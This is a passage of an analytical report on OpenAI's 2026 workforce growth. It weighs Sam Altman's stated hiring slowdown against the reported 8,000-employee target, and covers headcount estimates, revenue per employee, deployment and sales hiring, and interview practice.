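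Slower hiring would also have done little to close the gap. If each new employee cost $1 million a year in cash, the 1,900 people OpenAI added in 2025 would cost $1.9 billion a year, about 9% of that year's loss. The $1 million figure is close to the average salary at the British subsidiary and probably too high for a typical hire. Computing power was a far bigger expense. George Noble, a former Fidelity fund manager quoted by Tangermann, complained about the cost of chips, data centres and electricity rather than salaries.

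Financial pressure could still have contributed. Share awards use little cash but dilute existing investors, and slower hiring is easier to show those investors than a cut in computing costs. A company under financial pressure also has more reason to try AI before it fills a vacancy, so both explanations can be true.

The possible reasons for the slowdown would affect different jobs. If AI was the reason, hiring should slow most where agents can do the work and someone can easily check it. That means software engineering first, and perhaps routine customer support and data analysis. Hiring should slow less in sales to large companies and hardware design.

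If OpenAI slowed hiring to save money, it would probably protect the jobs that bring in revenue soon, including those of engineers who build advertising and paid products, and hold back on long-term research, experimental products and corporate functions such as recruiting. Hiring should pick up once the company raises money.

Growth in sales staff would fit either explanation, so engineering hiring is more informative. If OpenAI had plenty of money and still hired fewer engineers for its most profitable products, AI would be the likelier reason.

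In January, outsiders had no figures on hiring by department to test any of this. The developer job advertisements that prompted Oleg's question showed that OpenAI was still recruiting engineers, but not how many it wanted. Altman said that staff had built Codex into their daily work in very different ways, which was evidence that they used it heavily but not that OpenAI needed fewer people.

Altman's explanation deserves some weight because he helped decide the hiring plan and knew the reasons for it. But OpenAI sells the tools he credited, so saying that they let it hire fewer people also promoted them. Altman admitted in the same answer that urging companies to adopt AI could sound self-serving. The evidence for financial pressure was better at the time than the evidence that AI was saving labour, but Tangermann inferred that the pressure led to slower hiring.

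### Later remarks on AI and jobs

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Altman told CNBC-TV18 that some companies were "AI washing", or blaming AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. He said he didn't know how common this was, and that AI was really displacing some jobs too. He expected the effect on jobs to become noticeable within the next few years, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*.

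This doesn't contradict what Altman said in January, when he talked about slower growth and wanted to avoid layoffs. But a hiring slowdown can raise the same suspicion. Martha Gimbel, director of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, told Fortune that some companies blamed AI for the effects of shrinking margins and poor management. Tangermann suspected something similar of OpenAI.

The wider evidence on jobs was mixed. Rogelberg cites a survey of thousands of executives in four countries, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in February, in which nearly 90% said that AI had not affected employment at their companies over the previous three years. The Yale Budget Lab found no significant change in the mix of American occupations up to March 2026. But the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson had found a 13% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in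 the jobs most exposed to AI. These findings don't settle what happened at OpenAI, which used AI far more heavily than most employers, but they suggest that companies should provide evidence when they claim to need fewer people because of AI.

On 1 June, Altman told CNBC that the companies he knew that had adopted AI the most were "also the ones hiring the most", while those that talked about AI layoffs were generally adopting it the least. He called AI a "convenient way" to explain layoffs. *Sam Altman Says Companies Embracing AI the Most Are Actually Hiring* (2026) reported that he remained unsure how AI would affect employment but had become more optimistic as he watched companies adopt it.

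That is harder to reconcile with the January statement. OpenAI was one of the heaviest users of AI, and Altman had said that AI would let it grow more slowly. By June, Fortune and others had repeated the Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to have about 8,000 employees, so his new description may have suited the company better than the old one.

The two remarks can be reconciled. In January Altman predicted that companies slow to adopt AI would lose to those that used it aggressively. The winners might then hire more people because they had more business, even if each task took less labour. But his June observation is weak evidence that AI itself caused the hiring, because fast-growing young companies tend to hire a lot and try new tools early, and the companies Altman knows are not a random sample. He also did not retract his January statement by making the comparison, since a company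 can hire more than its rivals and still hire fewer people than it would have without AI.

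## The plan for 8,000 employees and the headcount that followed

Less than eight weeks after Altman's town hall, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to have about 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. To get there, it would have to add people more than twice as fast as in 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have published a headcount since, so outsiders can't tell how close it came. The better evidence suggests a year-end total between 6,000 and 8,000.

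### The March report

The Financial Times based its 21 March story on two unnamed sources. It reported that most of the new employees would work in product development, engineering, research and sales. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters or Bloomberg. The company doesn't appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the target since.

Many other outlets reported the plan but added little evidence. Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026*, for example, reprinted the Reuters text. Five days later, The Information's organisation chart gave the same figure of 4,500 employees, which may be a separate count or may come from the Financial Times.

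It is also unclear whether the 8,000 figure was a forecast. It may have been a budget ceiling, since companies often approve more jobs than they fill.

OpenAI had 285 days left in the year to add the 3,500 people, a 78% increase, so it had to grow by about 12 people a day, weekends included. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* attributes the figure of 12 a day to the Financial Times and describes it as the number of people OpenAI would have to hire. That is slightly too low, because 12 a day is net growth and OpenAI would also have to replace people who leave. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, it would have to hire about 14 people a day.

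The table compares the plan with earlier growth, using the estimates of about 2,100 employees at the end of 2024 and 4,000 at the end of 2025. For periods shorter than a year, the growth rate shows how much OpenAI would have grown in twelve months at the same pace.

| Period | Net growth | People a day | Annual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,270 | 3.5 | 153% |
| 2025 | 1,900 | 5.2 | 90% |
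| 1 January to 21 March 2026 | 500 | 6 | 71% |
| 21 March to 31 December 2026, as planned | 3,500 | 12 | 109% |
| All of 2026, if OpenAI met the target | 4,000 | 11 | 100% |

OpenAI's growth in the first eleven weeks of 2026 seems to fit the mildest reading of Altman's statement, in which the growth rate falls but the number of people added does not. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the increase of 500 is the difference between two round numbers. If the true counts were 4,100 and 4,400, OpenAI added only 300 people, or fewer than four a day. The plan for the rest of the year is much clearer, since it would roughly double the pace on either measure of daily growth.

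### Can the plan be squared with the January statement?

On the best estimates, OpenAI's target of 8,000 employees by the end of 2026 meant faster percentage growth than in 2025. Growth would have slowed only if the company finished the year with fewer than about 7,600 employees. The estimates therefore count against the easiest way to reconcile the target with Altman's hiring slowdown, which is that OpenAI would add more people but grow at a lower rate.

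That result depends on the headcount at the end of 2024, which is uncertain. If OpenAI had fewer than 2,000 people then, it more than doubled in 2025, and doubling again in 2026 would be slower growth in percentage terms. CIO and Leader's *OpenAI plans to scale upto 8,000 employees by 2026* gives "more than 1,500" for late 2024. If that were an exact year-end count, the growth rate would be 167% in 2025 and 100% in the 2026 plan. But "more than 1,500" is a minimum, possibly from some months before the year ended, and the former engineer Calvin French-Owen's recollections imply at least 2,000. Even with the lower figure, OpenAI planned to add 4,000 people in 2026 after adding 2,500 in 2025, which few listeners would call a dramatic slowdown.

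OpenAI may have planned to grow even faster and then cut the plan back to 8,000. Growing at the 2024 rate again would have taken it to about 10,100 people. If the cut halved the number of people to be added, the original plan would have been 12,000, three times the headcount at the start of the year. A company as ambitious as OpenAI might have considered such a plan, but no news organisation seems to have reported one. This explanation would also make almost any amount of hiring count as a slowdown.

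The remaining possibility is that OpenAI changed its mind, and there is some evidence that it had reason to. On 27 February it announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chip company NVIDIA. OpenAI also said in the announcement that weekly users of Codex had more than tripled since the start of the year, to 1.6 million. It therefore had more money and a fast-growing product to sell and support. If Altman's caution in January was partly financial, one would expect hiring to pick up after such a round.

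Altman probably knew in January that a large funding round was likely, since investors don't usually agree to put in $110 billion within a month. He may still have preferred not to base hiring on money that hadn't arrived.

Competition for business customers was the other likely reason. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) cited card-payment data suggesting that OpenAI was losing these customers to Anthropic, while ChatGPT remained popular with individuals. Entrepreneur's *Sam Altman Issued a ‘Code Red’* put Anthropic's lead at three to one among businesses buying AI for the first time, and presented the hiring plan as Altman's response to the problems behind his "code red" memo. But he sent that memo in December and promised slower growth in January, which would make little sense if the memo had led directly to a hiring drive. More plausibly, the losses to Anthropic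 continued into the new year and managers decided they needed more people.

A change of mind is the best explanation, but only because the other two fit the evidence badly. Nobody at OpenAI has publicly said that the plan changed. Altman also didn't say in January when the slowdown would begin, so he may have been describing growth in later years, or an intention that managers had not yet turned into a budget. In any of these cases, his statement was a poor guide to what OpenAI planned to do in 2026.

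### Headcount after March

The table lists the published totals for 2026, starting with the March report. It includes no company statements, court filings or securities filings, because none with a 2026 total appears to be public. The British subsidiary's latest accounts, which Ingham reported in October, cover 2025.

| Date | Employees | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | About 4,500 | Financial Times, via Tetley | Unnamed sources, round number |
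| 26 March | Roughly 4,500 | Palazzolo | May repeat the Financial Times |
| 22 April | 2,659 | Unify | Lower than its own count for New York |
| June | 10,021 | Revelio Labs | Probably includes many contractors |
| 16 July | Roughly 4,500 | Palazzolo | Probably not updated since March |
| Summer | 7,000 | TrueUp | Conflicts with its own valuation per employee |
| August to early December | None | | |

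If OpenAI still had 4,500 employees in mid-July, it would have needed to add about 21 people a day from then on to reach 8,000. But the 4,500 figure was probably out of date.

Revelio Labs' count may be more useful, even though it greatly overstates the total. It was about 1.9 times French-Owen's figure in mid-2025 and again about 1.9 times the press figure in the first quarter of 2026 (8,532 against 4,500). If the ratio stayed the same, its June count of 10,021 would correspond to about 5,300 employees. OpenAI would have added about 800 people in roughly three months, or between eight and nine a day. That would be faster than in 2025 but well short of the 12 a day it needed.

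If OpenAI kept adding eight or nine people a day, it would have about 6,900 employees by the end of December, or about 7,300 if it instead kept growing by the same percentage each quarter. Both projections are sensitive to how much Revelio Labs was overcounting in June. If it was overcounting by a factor of 2.1, OpenAI had only about 4,800 employees then and was growing more slowly than in 2025.

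No reliable figure exists for the end of 2026, so outsiders can only estimate a range. If OpenAI added about five people a day from 21 March, as it did in 2025, it would finish the year with about 6,000 employees. If it met its target, it would have 8,000. The true number is probably between the two, and around 7,000 seems a reasonable central guess.

With 7,000 employees at the end of 2026, OpenAI would have grown by 75% that year, compared with 90% in 2025, but added about 3,000 people, compared with 1,900. Even with 6,000, it would have added slightly more people than the year before. Net growth would have fallen below its 2025 level only if the year-end headcount was under 5,900, which would require weaker hiring than any of the better evidence suggests.

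### Signs of a freeze or a lower target

Job advertisements suggest that OpenAI had not stopped hiring, though they are only a rough check. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a small tracker that copies public job boards, counted 749 open roles across 33 teams on 21 August. A company that had frozen hiring would normally take down most of its advertisements.

The number of advertisements is a much weaker guide to the speed of hiring. At 14 new employees a day, OpenAI would fill 749 vacancies in under eight weeks, but one advertisement can lead to several hires and others lead to none. The oldest advertisement on FirstIn's list, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years and looks more like an ongoing call for applications than a specific vacancy. Revelio Labs counted 1,649 active postings in 2026, 105% more than in 2025, which is at least consistent with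 rapid hiring.

No major news organisation appears to have reported by early December that OpenAI had lowered its target, frozen hiring across the company or made large layoffs. The absence of layoff reports is fairly good evidence that there were no large layoffs, since they would almost certainly have leaked. The absence of reports about the target is not good evidence that OpenAI kept it, because the company never publicly committed to 8,000 employees and could drop the number without announcing it.

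At least 11 senior executives and project leaders had left OpenAI since April, according to 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese technology report from July. They included Fidji Simo, then second-in-command, who stepped down for health reasons, and three leaders of the Stargate data-centre project who went to Meta. The article also reports that OpenAI downgraded or closed work on video generation, hardware and AI for science while it concentrated on business customers.

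The eleven departures amount to about 0.2% of the workforce, so they hardly affect the headcount. The closed projects matter more, because their staff could fill jobs on other teams that OpenAI would otherwise have advertised. How many moved and how many left the company is unknown.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this in August and said the team remained. Either way, reorganising one team is not evidence of a company-wide freeze.

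### Revenue per employee in 2026

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second quarter and nearly three times as much as a year earlier. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives second-quarter revenue as $6.7 billion. The next table divides the third-quarter figure by several possible values of average headcount, and the annual column multiplies the result by four.

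| Average headcount, July to September | Assumption | Revenue per employee, quarter | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | No growth since March | $2.2 million | $8.9 million |
| 5,300 | Growth at the 2025 pace | $1.9 million | $7.5 million |
| 5,700 | Revelio Labs' count, scaled down | $1.8 million | $7.0 million |
| 6,300 | On course for 8,000 | $1.6 million | $6.3 million |
| 10,021 | Revelio Labs' June count, unadjusted | $1.0 million | $4.0 million |

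In the middle three rows, which are the plausible ones, revenue per employee is between $6.3 million and $7.5 million a year. That is roughly half to three-quarters more than the 2025 figure of about $4.3 million. The vendor's unadjusted count for 2026 should be compared only with its unadjusted count for 2025, and using both gives an increase of about 70%. Revenue per employee clearly rose, although its level is very uncertain.

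Between the second and third quarters, revenue per employee rose by between 20% and 35%, depending on how fast OpenAI was hiring. People don't become that much more productive in three months, so the growth in revenue per employee doesn't measure how much more productive AI made OpenAI's staff. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the jump in revenue to demand for newer models and business products. According to Dina, Bloomberg also mentioned large price cuts and a push into AI agents.

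OpenAI's annualised revenue then stalled. It was about $50 billion at the end of September and about the same at the end of November, roughly 20% less than the company had hoped for, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. If the company kept hiring 5 to 12 people a day, its annualised revenue per employee fell by 5% to 10% in those two months. Its staff presumably had AI tools at least as good in November as in September.

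Landymore explains that OpenAI calculates the $50 billion by combining the money from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. Multiplying the last quarter's revenue by four would give $40 billion. Part of the difference may be that September was a better month than July. Using $50 billion instead of actual revenue would raise every figure in the table by a quarter.

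OpenAI's revenue per employee is also hard to compare with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Two companies with identical customers and equally productive staff could therefore report quite different figures.

OpenAI's mix of customers also changed, which helps explain the hiring. At the start of the year, consumers brought in about 60% of its revenue and businesses 40%. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI IPO前夕* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that chief financial officer Sarah Friar told investors the proportions had reversed by August. Another million ChatGPT subscribers require few extra employees, but large companies expect someone to negotiate a contract and help them install the product. OpenAI can therefore need many more people to keep revenue growing, even as revenue per employee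 rises.

### How the planned listing affects staffing

The expected date of OpenAI's stock-market listing kept changing. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) said a debut was possible that year. OpenAI filed its confidential paperwork in June, and that month Altman told staff to expect a listing "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). In August, Friar told staff it would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). Altman paused the plan in September, and by December the company was again preparing for 2027.

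On 3 December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sent staff a memo that made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main measure of success, replacing the number of users. The term means expected future revenue converted to its value today. With a discount rate of 10%, for example, $110 million of revenue a year from now counts as $100 million. Brockman asked employees to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*.

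Brockman wrote that most projects should have a horizon of about six months because two years is an extremely long time in AI. 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's story, adds that he made exceptions for some long-term investments, such as using AI to develop drugs, and for keeping OpenAI's general reasoning models at the frontier.

As reported, the memo set no limit on hiring. Brockman's comments on efficiency were about computing power. He wrote that "the more compute efficient we are", the more of that power OpenAI could use to earn revenue. His instructions could still change who gets hired. Under a six-month horizon, a salesperson who can bring in contracts by the summer is easier to justify than a researcher whose work may produce results in 2029, or a junior engineer who needs half a year of training.

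Share awards give future shareholders a more direct reason to care about headcount. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, while Landymore gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion. Companies usually exclude share awards from adjusted figures. If awards made up the whole $2.6 billion difference, they cost $1.6 million to $2 million per employee at an annual rate, slightly more than in 2025. This is an upper estimate because other items probably account for some of the difference.

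By the end of the year, OpenAI had good financial reasons to slow hiring. Besides missing its revenue goal, it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after reducing the amount it sought, according to a Financial Times report that Landymore cites. But sales stalled only after September, and Brockman sent his memo four weeks before the end of 2026. The stall and the memo are more likely to affect hiring in 2027 than to explain a large shortfall from the 8,000 target in 2026.

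## The jobs and offices OpenAI expanded in 2026

Much of OpenAI's visible expansion in 2026 was in selling AI to companies and helping them install it. OpenAI also planned a much larger office in Dublin, added policy and recruiting staff, and hired several well-known researchers. It doesn't appear to have published its hires by department, so the evidence comes from announcements, job advertisements and online profiles.

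### Technical ambassadors and the Deployment Company

According to Reuters, the March report of a plan for 8,000 employees mentioned specialists in "technical ambassadorship" who would help businesses make better use of OpenAI's tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* linked much of the planned hiring to Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running agents inside a company's workflows. "Technical ambassador" is probably a description rather than a job title. The closest match on OpenAI's careers page at the end of June was AI deployment engineer, with vacancies in San Francisco, New York, Washington, London, Paris and Singapore.

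OpenAI also employs forward deployed engineers, who build software inside a customer's organisation, as the data company Palantir has long done. On 11 May, OpenAI launched a separate business for this work, the OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo). OpenAI (2026) announced that it would own a majority of DeployCo, which had more than $4 billion of initial investment and 19 partner firms, led by the investment company TPG.

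OpenAI staffed DeployCo largely through acquisitions. It agreed to buy Tomoro, a British consulting firm, for its roughly 150 engineers and deployment specialists. In July, DeployCo agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that the deal would bring the number of DeployCo engineers to "hundreds". Both deals needed regulatory approval when OpenAI announced them. By late July, DeployCo was still choosing its first customers and OpenAI planned to lend it some engineers, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

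Tomoro's 150 people equal about 13 days of growth at the planned rate of 12 people a day, or 5% of the roughly 3,000 people OpenAI may have added in 2026. If the two firms brought 300 people, the share would be 10%. A headcount that excludes subsidiaries would include none of them. The engineers on loan do not add to the total. OpenAI also gained engineers through its March deals for Promptfoo and Astral, but it is unclear how many.

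### Why selling agents takes people

An agent that does part of a company's work takes more setup than ChatGPT. It needs access to the company's records, permission to act on them, and staff who know when to overrule it. OpenAI's announcement describes how DeployCo would handle this setup. The best-documented example is the Spanish bank BBVA, an early customer of OpenAI's own deployment engineers.

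1. Engineers look for the work where AI would help most. BBVA wanted to automate the writing of credit documents, a yearly task. OpenAI's engineers suggested a system that would reassess borrowers every week or day, as DeployCo's technology chief, Arnaud Fournier, explained in The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth, falling AI prices*.
2. They agree with the customer's managers on a few processes to start with.
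3. They connect the model to the customer's data, software and controls. A credit agent, for example, has to read loan records without exposing them to staff who have no right to see them.
4. They build the system and test it on realistic cases. BBVA's own team had spent months on its credit tool. An OpenAI engineer proposed adding agents that check other agents' output, and accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to 赵.
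5. The customer's staff start using the system, and the engineers report the model's weaknesses to OpenAI's researchers.

The engineer may not be responsible for all of BBVA's improvement. Fournier said the bank's system also got much better as OpenAI's models advanced from GPT-5.0 to GPT-5.5. BBVA is one of DeployCo's founding partners, so it has an interest in the method looking good.

Coding agents can speed up the third and fourth steps, but they help much less with the negotiations around those steps. If coding takes 40% of a project and agents halve that time, the project takes 80% as long, and the same engineers can serve 25% more customers. If demand triples, OpenAI would still need 2.4 times as many engineers.

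These engineers can't serve many customers at once, because OpenAI places one to five of them with each customer for months or even years. A staff of 300 working in threes could handle 100 customers at a time, but more than a million businesses use OpenAI's products. This is presumably why OpenAI also committed $150 million to a network of partners, including Accenture, Bain and Boston Consulting Group, that help sell and install its tools.

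### Anthropic's lead among new business buyers

Competition with Anthropic gave OpenAI a reason to spend on this work. The evidence usually cited comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that in February, Anthropic won about 70% of its direct contests with OpenAI among businesses on Ramp that were buying AI for the first time. Anthropic was therefore more than twice as likely as OpenAI to win such a customer. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) misstated this as "70 percent more likely".

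Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), published on 18 March, put Anthropic's share of spending by first-time buyers at over 73%. Anthropic and OpenAI had been level ten weeks earlier, and OpenAI had led by 60 to 40 in early December. OpenAI had therefore only recently lost its lead when Altman promised slower growth in late January, but it was far behind by the time the plan for 8,000 people leaked. This makes it more plausible that managers changed their minds about hiring in between.

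Ramp also tracks the share of all its business customers that pay each AI company. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%. In October Anthropic led by 44.8% to 40.6%, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026). The spring and autumn percentages are not directly comparable. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* put OpenAI's share at 39.5% in June, down 0.1 points from May. That would mean a jump of about seven points between April and May, so Ramp probably changed its sample or method.

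Ramp counts payments by corporate card and invoice. Its adoption figures treat a firm with one cheap subscription the same as a firm that spends millions. Anthropic's lead also doesn't mean OpenAI's customers were leaving. Ramp's earlier report, *Anthropic's breakout month*, found that about 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and that both companies lost around 4% of their business customers a month.

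Сизов (2026) noted in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* that Ramp's data cover more than 70,000 American firms but lean towards technology companies and leave out large enterprises that manage their spending through other providers. These enterprises are the customers most likely to need engineers on site. Ramp's figures are therefore good evidence that OpenAI had a problem with smaller and newer business customers, but much weaker evidence about DeployCo's market.

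Kharazian found that, among Ramp's customers, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. Winning or keeping a few of those accounts can easily justify the cost of a senior salesperson.

### New sales leaders

OpenAI changed its head of sales twice in about a year. Denise Dresser, formerly chief executive of the messaging company Slack, became chief revenue officer after Aliisa Rosenthal left. OpenAI then chose Dali Rajic, president of the security company Wiz, to replace Dresser, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Hires New Chief Revenue Officer After Less Than a Year* (2026). Rajic started on 24 August.

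Rajic's first major hire was Brian McCarthy, who came from SpaceX to be vice president of worldwide sales. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*, reported that the job was new and that McCarthy would help expand the sales team. An unnamed source told Forlini that Rajic had also recruited two sales executives from the data company Snowflake. In November, Haranas (2026) reported in *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud* that OpenAI had hired five executives from Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses to work with partner firms.

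Hiring a replacement such as Rajic doesn't increase the headcount, and filling a new post such as McCarthy's adds only one person. These appointments matter more as a sign of OpenAI's plans, since a company rarely creates the post of worldwide sales chief unless it expects its sales team to grow.

The size of that team is harder to establish. *Member of GTM Staff* (GTM stands for go-to-market) is a common job title at OpenAI, and *What I learned by reviewing every "Member of GTM Staff" profile* found 607 people using it on LinkedIn on 15 May. Excluding empty profiles and people who don't sell, such as recruiters and communications staff, left 390. Rosenthal's group had more than 300 people when she left in 2025, so sales staff may have grown by less than 30% in about a year, more slowly than the company as a whole. But the two counts probably don't cover the same jobs, and a LinkedIn search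 misses anyone with a different title or no profile.

Advertising was a smaller new source of jobs. Early in the year OpenAI had seven advertising vacancies, most for engineers to build the ad system, according to Digiday's *OpenAI is hiring engineers, not ad sellers*. By 6 May, PPC Land (2026) counted 19 advertising vacancies in seven cities, including London, Tokyo and São Paulo, out of 658 OpenAI vacancies in total.

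### Dublin, policy, recruiting and research

On 27 July, OpenAI announced that it would lease a large new office in Dublin and hire 250 people there over two years, in engineering and support operations. It already had more than 100 staff in the city and expected to reach 350, according to The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026). If OpenAI hires at a steady pace, about 50 of the 250 will have started by the end of 2026, less than 2% of the company's likely growth that year.

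OpenAI also appointed a managing director for Asia-Pacific, based in Singapore, who was to start in June, according to exchange4media. The recruitment site Zero G Talent found that most OpenAI vacancies in London and Delhi were for people who sell its tools or help customers install them, but gave no full count.

OpenAI's policy team grew by a handful of people. In September the company made three appointments in state policy, one each for the American Northeast, the Southeast and cyber defence. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) linked them to a wave of state AI bills. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also recruited Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump White House's AI Action Plan, to run a new team called Strategic Futures from July. OpenAI hired these people largely for their experience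 and contacts in government.

In June, Liz Wamai became OpenAI's head of recruiting after more than three years at Netflix. In an undated advertisement, OpenAI sought a *Recruiting Optimization Manager* to build hiring systems that could cope as it "continues to grow rapidly and globally". A company preparing to hire far fewer people would be more likely to shrink its recruiting department. The investment also seems inconsistent with OpenAI being short of money and cutting back on corporate functions.

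OpenAI also hired a small but expensive group of senior researchers. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz joined from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab less than two weeks before Altman's statement (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup*, 2026). Ruoming Pang followed from Meta, where his pay package was reportedly worth over $200 million, and OpenAI also hired Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw (Haranas, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, 2026). In June it recruited Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Google's Gemini models. These six hires barely affect the headcount, but they fit Altman's view that AI was still a long way from doing research without people.

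The table separates the people OpenAI had in post or had appointed from its plans.

| Area | In post or appointed | Plans, vacancies and unfinished deals |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment engineers | More than 100 in OpenAI's own team | About 150 from Tomoro, and an undisclosed number from Northslope |
| Dublin | More than 100 | 250 more by mid-2028 |
| Sales leadership | Rajic and McCarthy | A larger sales team, with no published target |
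| Advertising | No public count | 19 vacancies in May |
| State policy | Three appointments in September | No published target |

### Why job listings are a poor guide

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, found that the share of OpenAI's vacancies in sales and related work rose from 18% to 28% over a year. Anthropic's share rose more, from 17% to 31%. A count of OpenAI's vacancies by department just before and just after January 2026 would better test whether engineering hiring slowed, but none appears to be public.

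OpenAI could have been hiring more people in every department, including engineering, even as sales took a larger share of its vacancies. Suppose it had 350 vacancies at the start of that year and 700 at the end, roughly the doubling that Revelio Labs reports for its postings. Sales vacancies would have risen from 63 to 196, and all others from 287 to 504.

Jobs that are hard to fill also inflate the count. If a company hires 10 salespeople and 10 researchers every month, but a sales job takes one month to fill and a research job takes six, its website will show 10 sales vacancies and 60 research vacancies at any time.

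OpenAI's own job categories also make its hiring harder to classify. At the end of June, it advertised in several cities for an AI deployment engineer for start-ups, and listed the job under Technical Success in Paris but under Go To Market in London. Depending on how a researcher sorts these jobs, the same hiring could count as growth in engineering or in sales.

### Junior staff

The little evidence on junior jobs comes mostly from sales. In the LinkedIn count from May, sales staff had a median of 13 years' work experience, and account executives, who negotiate with customers, had spent a median of 10 years in sales. These figures include people who joined before 2026, so they don't show whether OpenAI had become less willing to hire beginners.

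OpenAI had not stopped hiring altogether. The job board DiversityJobs carried an OpenAI advertisement for a sales development representative in San Francisco. This is usually a first job in sales, and involves finding and contacting possible customers, then passing the promising ones to a more senior colleague.

OpenAI was also trying to automate some of that work. It advertised for a data scientist, in *Data Scientist, GTM Growth Products*, to help build systems that let the sales organisation "scale faster than headcount". AI agents would look for opportunities and do simple tasks, while people handled the cases that need judgement. This is the clearest sign that OpenAI wanted AI to limit hiring outside engineering, and junior staff would probably feel the effect first. But the advert describes an aim, and OpenAI has not published figures on how many sales jobs the systems have made unnecessary.

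There appear to be no public figures on the experience levels of the engineers OpenAI hired. Its purchase of Tomoro brought in what it called experienced engineers, which fits a preference for senior staff. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to prefer them, since a bank, for example, is unlikely to let a recent graduate redesign its credit checks.

### How well the mix fits Altman's explanation

If Altman's explanation was right, hiring should have slowed most in software engineering, and the rising share of sales vacancies is consistent with that. But OpenAI was also shifting from consumers to business customers, which would have raised that share even without coding agents. The March plan included product development and engineering among the areas that would get most of the new staff, so managers still expected to need more engineers in 2026, even with AI.

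Support hiring fits Altman's explanation less well. Among Ramp's customers, customer success and support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian suggested that these teams may be buying customer service chatbots. If "support operations" in Dublin means customer support, OpenAI was planning to hire people for work that other companies were starting to hand to AI. OpenAI may have had many more customers to support, or needed people to handle the difficult cases that chatbots pass to them.

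OpenAI seems to have grown least in the areas it reportedly cut back or closed, such as video generation and hardware. There is no sign that AI had taken over those teams' work.

OpenAI's partner network also makes it harder to tell whether AI let the company manage with fewer people. When a consultant from Accenture installs OpenAI's tools at a bank, OpenAI can gain revenue without adding an employee. Its revenue per employee would rise even if the installation took as many hours of human work as before.

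## How OpenAI interviews and selects candidates

When Altman announced the hiring slowdown, he also said that OpenAI's interviews hadn't changed enough, and described a test in which candidates would use AI to do weeks of work in minutes. By December 2026 OpenAI had tried a few new kinds of interview, but there was little sign that it was using the one Altman described. In the first half of the year, candidates who posted about their interviews still reported ordinary coding tests.

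### The process before 2026

OpenAI's *Interview guide* sets out five stages. It is undated and was online in July 2026, but university careers pages from 2025 describe a similar process.

1. Recruiters review the application, usually within a week.
2. A recruiter or hiring manager talks to the candidate about their experience and goals.
3. The candidate takes one or more skills tests, which vary by team. They include take-home projects, technical tests and pair coding, in which the candidate programs alongside an interviewer.
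4. Four to six people interview the candidate for a total of four to six hours, over one or two days. These interviews take place by video unless the candidate prefers to visit the San Francisco office.
5. OpenAI decides within a week and may ask for references.

In engineering interviews, OpenAI looks for well-designed solutions, high-quality code, fast programs and good test coverage. It also judges how well candidates communicate.

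Outside accounts differ on how hard the tests were. The University of Miami's *Get a job at OpenAI* (2025) described the first engineering test as a one-hour online exercise of easy to medium difficulty. Harvard FAS Career Services' *How to get and ace interviews at OpenAI* (2025) warned that the coding questions tended to be "very, very hard". The two guides may describe different stages or teams.

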